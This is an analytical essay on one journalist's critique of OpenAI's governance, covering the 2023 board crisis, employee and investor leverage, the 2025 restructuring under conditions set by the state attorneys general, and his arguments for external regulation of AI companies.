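In October 2026, Lovely wrote again about the power of OpenAI's employees, this time over political donations by Greg Brockman, the company's president. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. Brockman then told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*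 (Stan, 2026). In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), a Semafor article based on internal messages, Lovely credits the employees with the reversal. Yildirim describes a wider backlash, so the employees may not have been the only cause.

The employees won far less than in 2023, since the committee had already received half the money and Brockman remained president. But they were opposing one of the company's leaders, whereas those who signed the 2023 letter had demanded what Altman, Microsoft and the investors already wanted. In *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, a newsletter post from May 2026, Lovely argued that AI workers can strongly influence whether their employers sign a military contract, but he did not expect them to stop those companies from building machines that replace human labor. Even on contracts, their record is mixed. Google let a Pentagon contract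 lapse in 2019 after its staff objected, but in 2026 it signed a new one for classified work even though more than 600 employees had asked it to refuse.

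## Could a nonprofit board check the company?

Lovely gives his verdict on OpenAI's governance in one sentence of the Jacobin essay. He writes that OpenAI set up its unusual model specifically to prevent "the corrupting influence of profit-seeking", but that The Atlantic was right to say "the money always wins". The paragraphs before that sentence supply the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge to keep the pursuit of profit from steering the company.
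2. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive.
3. Microsoft and the staff, who supplied the money and the labor, reversed the decision.
4. So the board's formal control did not restrain the company.

Lovely states the first three more or less outright. The fourth is an inference from the line he borrowed from The Atlantic, and it is weaker than that line, which includes the word "always." Lovely never argues that no nonprofit board could control a company.

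The essay describes a second case in which financial interests prevailed. Lovely cites a New York Times report that DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised their pay and stock awards, and they stayed. But Google already owned DeepMind, so it was keeping control of its own company. OpenAI is the only case in which people with money at stake defeated the people who were legally in charge.

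Discussing the Jacobin article on the radio program This Is Hell!, Lovely questioned whether the nonprofit itself could be trusted, rather than whether it could control the company. OpenAI had pledged all profits above the investors' caps to the nonprofit, which was supposed to share them with the world, but Lovely said "we just have to take their word for it". He slightly overstated the point, because state attorneys general can hold a charity to its purpose. Still, a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity leaves the directors a lot of choice.

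### How much one defeat can show

The first premise has good support. Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI's founders had been very nervous about an incentive for unlimited profit. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, OpenAI told investors in its agreements that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that the company could put all its cash into research.

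Yet Lovely's later reporting suggests a second motive. Rose Chan Loui, the UCLA specialist in nonprofits, told his newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that emails released through Musk's lawsuit show that the need to recruit drove the founders' thinking. Both motives may have been real. But if recruiting came first, the founders mainly needed a structure that would convince idealistic researchers, whether or not it would hold up in a fight with investors.

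Lovely's own explanation of the firing raises a harder problem for his verdict. If the directors dismissed Altman because they mistrusted him, they were not blocking a profitable product for the sake of the mission, so their defeat does not show what would have happened if they had tried. It shows, more narrowly, that people with money at stake could overrule the board on who ran the company. That is still serious, because a board that cannot choose its chief executive will struggle to control much else.

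One objection is that the directors lost because they handled the firing badly, as Sutskever later suggested. A larger board with the same legal powers might have survived if it had a permanent successor ready and had published its reasons.

This objection better explains why the board lost so quickly than why it lost at all. Even well-prepared directors would have depended on employees who could leave and on an investor willing to hire all of them. We cannot cleanly separate the effect of poor preparation from the effect of that dependence, because we cannot know how a better board would have fared that week.

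Altman's firing and return also don't show that nonprofit boards are unfit to run large organizations. *Profit or Purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Capitalisn't about OpenAI, points out that most universities and many hospitals are nonprofits. They have no shareholders, like OpenAI in its first years. OpenAI's later design was unusual because it added investors and staff with equity while leaving a charity in control.

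Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* calls this kind of design "aligned structuring", which means dividing control and cash flows among a start-up's founders, investors and other stakeholders so that the public interest takes priority over profit. It treats OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as the leading examples. The definition is useful here because it separates control from money. In November 2023 OpenAI's independent directors had control but no financial stake, while employees who had no vote were weeks away from a payout. Keeping the directors free of financial interests protected their judgment but left them with nothing to offer the people whose cooperation they needed.

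### What investors asked for after the firing

In the April 2025 newsletter post, Lovely wrote that after the firing, investors "reportedly" began demanding that OpenAI shed its quasi-nonprofit status. He was relying on other reporters, but the terms of two funding rounds support the claim. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit business. Under the terms of a $40 billion round in 2025, OpenAI would have to return $20 billion if it did not convert by the end of that year.

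These terms count against the strongest reading of "the money always wins". Investors who believed the nonprofit board was powerless would have had little reason to make $26.6 billion conditional on ending its control. Lovely made a similar point, calling the firing a potent reminder to investors that the board was formally in charge and owed its duty to humanity. Although the board lost, it had shown investors that it could remove the chief executive of a company in which they had invested billions.

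OpenAI announced in late 2024 that it planned to restructure. Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have given up control and become a rich charitable foundation. Twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, opposed this in a brief to the court hearing Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was fundamental to OpenAI's mission and that OpenAI had used this structure to recruit people.

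One of the twelve, Todor Markov, was more cynical in a separate declaration, saying OpenAI had used its Charter as a "smokescreen" that attracted idealistic staff while "providing no real check" on the company's growth. It is hard to argue both that nonprofit control was essential and that the principles behind it never restrained anyone. The former employees could reply that they wanted the court to make a neglected promise binding. That position is coherent, but it concedes a good deal to Lovely's 2024 verdict.

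The legal scholars Lovely interviewed put a very high value on the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless" because she thought it could do more than any ordinary watchdog group. Her UCLA colleague Michael Dorff, who runs an institute for business law, said he saw no amount of money that would let the nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did. An unnamed former OpenAI employee compared the nonprofit to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology that held a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project in 1943, and asked what price could justify selling that interest.

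The analogy assumes that whoever holds the controlling interest can steer the project. The events of November 2023 are the best evidence that OpenAI's board could not, at least when staff and investors united against it. Neither scholar addresses this evidence in the remarks Lovely quotes, and he doesn't press them on it, though he had written 15 months earlier that the money wins.

Lovely's reporting mostly reconciles the two positions. A board can lose a fight over its chief executive and still hold powers worth keeping. Nonprofit control affected decisions that never led to a confrontation, because the for-profit arm's managers had a duty to put the mission ahead of profit in their daily work. It also gave public officials a way to intervene. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which former employees, Nobel laureates and civil society leaders sent to the attorneys general in April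 2025, argued that removing nonprofit control would weaken the states' power to protect the public as OpenAI's beneficiary.

### OpenAI's case in May 2025

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, but the nonprofit would continue to control it. Lovely doubted that opponents of the plan had won. In *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, published the same day in the newsletter Obsolete, he predicted that OpenAI would remove the profit caps and that investors would therefore not ask for their money back.

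Ten days later OpenAI's lawyers defended the new plan in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. A coalition of California nonprofits had asked Bonta to intervene, and one of its leaders passed the letter to Lovely, who reported on it in his newsletter Obsolete.

The lawyers' main practical argument was that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of the nonprofit structure. Lovely writes that this directly contradicts a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed, but both can be true, because a round can attract more money than it needs even if many investors stay away.

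Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a better objection. He argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested did not really limit OpenAI's ability to raise funds, so the purpose of the change must be to escape the mandate to benefit humanity. ProMarket cites an estimate that OpenAI attracted over $20 billion under the capped structure. But some later investors gave money on the condition that the structure would change, so the total does not prove that they would have kept funding the old one. OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it leaves the legal question open, because easier fundraising advances the mission only if the company still serves it.

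The lawyers also said that the nonprofit would stay in control. It could dismiss the new corporation's directors, and would receive a large block of shares and access to OpenAI's technology and staff. Lovely answered that the mission came first under the old agreement, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation have to weigh it against shareholders' returns, and the threat of dismissal does not change that duty. He added that legal scholars had found no case in which a Delaware public benefit corporation had been held liable for neglecting its purpose. The finance chief of SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, said of the revised plan that "nothing has really changed".

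Two passages of the letter concerned November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers denied that Microsoft had ever controlled the company, in terms of either corporate governance or antitrust law. Lovely replied that Altman's threat to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft had probably been pivotal in bringing him back. Both claims can be true, because Microsoft could have had practical power over OpenAI without legal control. Lovely's original argument depends on that distinction.

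The lawyers also said there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed Altman only for the money. A former employee who had signed the staff letter told Lovely that this was "a blatant lie", because people had millions of dollars at stake in the share sale and had discussed it constantly. The former employee also said that many colleagues did not trust Altman but signed because they thought the company would collapse otherwise. By this account, money was not the only motive, as the lawyers said, but they were wrong to deny that it mattered.

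### What the attorneys general accepted

On 28 October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring, provided that OpenAI met a list of conditions twenty paragraphs long. In Obsolete, Lovely published the new corporation's charter and went through the conditions. They changed the nonprofit's position as follows:

| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
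|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the chief executive | The nonprofit board could do it directly | The corporation's board decides, and the nonprofit alone appoints and removes that board |
| Duty of those running the company | Mission ahead of profit in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise directors also weigh shareholders' interests |
| Stopping a release | The nonprofit board, through its general control | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt |
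| Share of the proceeds | Everything above the investors' caps | 26 percent of the stock, and more if OpenAI's value grows over tenfold within 15 years |
| State supervision | Attorneys general could enforce charity law | They also hold regular meetings with OpenAI and get 21 days' notice before any cut in the nonprofit's governance rights |

Lovely called this "a relative win on governance" compared with the previous proposal, but considered it weaker than the old arrangement, under which profit did not, "at least in theory", affect the board's decisions. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped to organize the open letters, welcomed the safety provisions but pointed out that the power to replace the corporation's directors means little when the two boards have almost the same members. Markov thought the result was better than he had expected, because the nonprofit's directors keep a duty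 to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce.

The safety committee's power to halt a release may be the most useful of these provisions, given the events of 2023. The old board also had authority over releases, but its best-known act was dismissing the chief executive, which threatened everyone's job and payout. Delaying one model would threaten much less, so a committee might dare to do it. The conditions do nothing about the pressure that defeated the old board, because employees can still leave together and their shares no longer have a cap.

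The financial terms are harder to judge than Lovely's description of "an enormous loss" suggests. The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025. Lovely used an estimate, based on work by the economist Anton Korinek, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. With the caps on investors' returns in place, the nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that sum. A 26 percent stake would come to about $8 trillion, before any extra shares. But if OpenAI becomes very successful without approaching that value, its investors might never have reached their caps, and the nonprofit could have received little under the old terms. The nonprofit gave up most of the potential gains from AGI in return for a large share of OpenAI's value in more ordinary outcomes, which is a strange trade for a charity founded on the expectation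 of AGI.

Lovely's wider complaint was that the attorneys general had not applied the law. The legal experts he consulted over the year repeatedly told him that OpenAI should have had to prove that the change would advance its mission. He concluded that the question was political in practice, because both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become enormously powerful. He wrote that it had always been hard to imagine any outcome "but OpenAI and its investors getting their way". This is close to his 2024 verdict, but the facts he reports are more mixed. Investors got rid of the caps entirely, but they had to accept conditions on governance because the attorneys general could block the deal and OpenAI could not replace them as it had replaced its directors.

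Musk's lawsuit was the last serious obstacle to the restructuring. The judge had indicated that she could block it if Musk had standing to sue, but in May 2026 the jury rejected his case, and the new structure stayed in place. Musk had argued that his $44 million in donations depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, so his defeat does not settle whether the restructuring served the public. Enforcement now falls to the attorneys general, who reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks their conditions.

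Elected officials may need public encouragement to do that, and there was little sign of it at the trial. In *More and more, and everyone loses*, Wachspress (2026) describes going to the Oakland courthouse on the fifth day to see what the protesters were angry about and finding more cameras than protesters.

### Control from outside the company

Lovely had been arguing for outside control well before the restructuring went through. In *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, a Current Affairs interview from after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he said the companies' voluntary safety commitments had "no teeth". His example was an OpenAI team meant to work out how to control superintelligent AI. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, reportedly never delivered it, and disbanded the team within about a year. Lovely wanted legal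 liability for companies that ignore best practices, protection for whistleblowers, and eventually an agreement between the United States and China.

He applied the same thinking to the nonprofit in his October 2025 post. He wrote that OpenAI is only one company, and that others could overtake it if it slowed down for safety. He suggested that the nonprofit might therefore do more good as a truly independent organization with $150 billion and a mission to lobby for binding safeguards on advanced AI. This contradicts the scholars who told him that no sum could replace control, but it fits his account of 2023 better than their view does. If the board could not restrain OpenAI in practice, selling that control for enough money to influence governments might be a good bargain. But it would be hard to make the nonprofit independent, since the directors negotiating the sale would be largely the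 same people who ran the company.

Lovely goes further in the 2026 book, arguing that without regulation, competing companies will work on making AI behave as intended only as much as it helps them compete. If he is right, even a nonprofit board with complete control of OpenAI would restrain only one competitor. He proposes that the public demand an end to the whole effort to replace human labor. When AI company employees called in July 2026 for tools to pace development, Lovely titled his response "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence".

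Reviewers have discussed this argument about power over the industry more than how a company should arrange its board. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a September 2026 review in the magazine that ran Lovely's original essay, reads the book as a work of political economy and agrees that managing AI's risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Publishers Weekly, in a notice Lovely quotes on the book's website, praises its "unsettling perspective" on letting AI develop without oversight.
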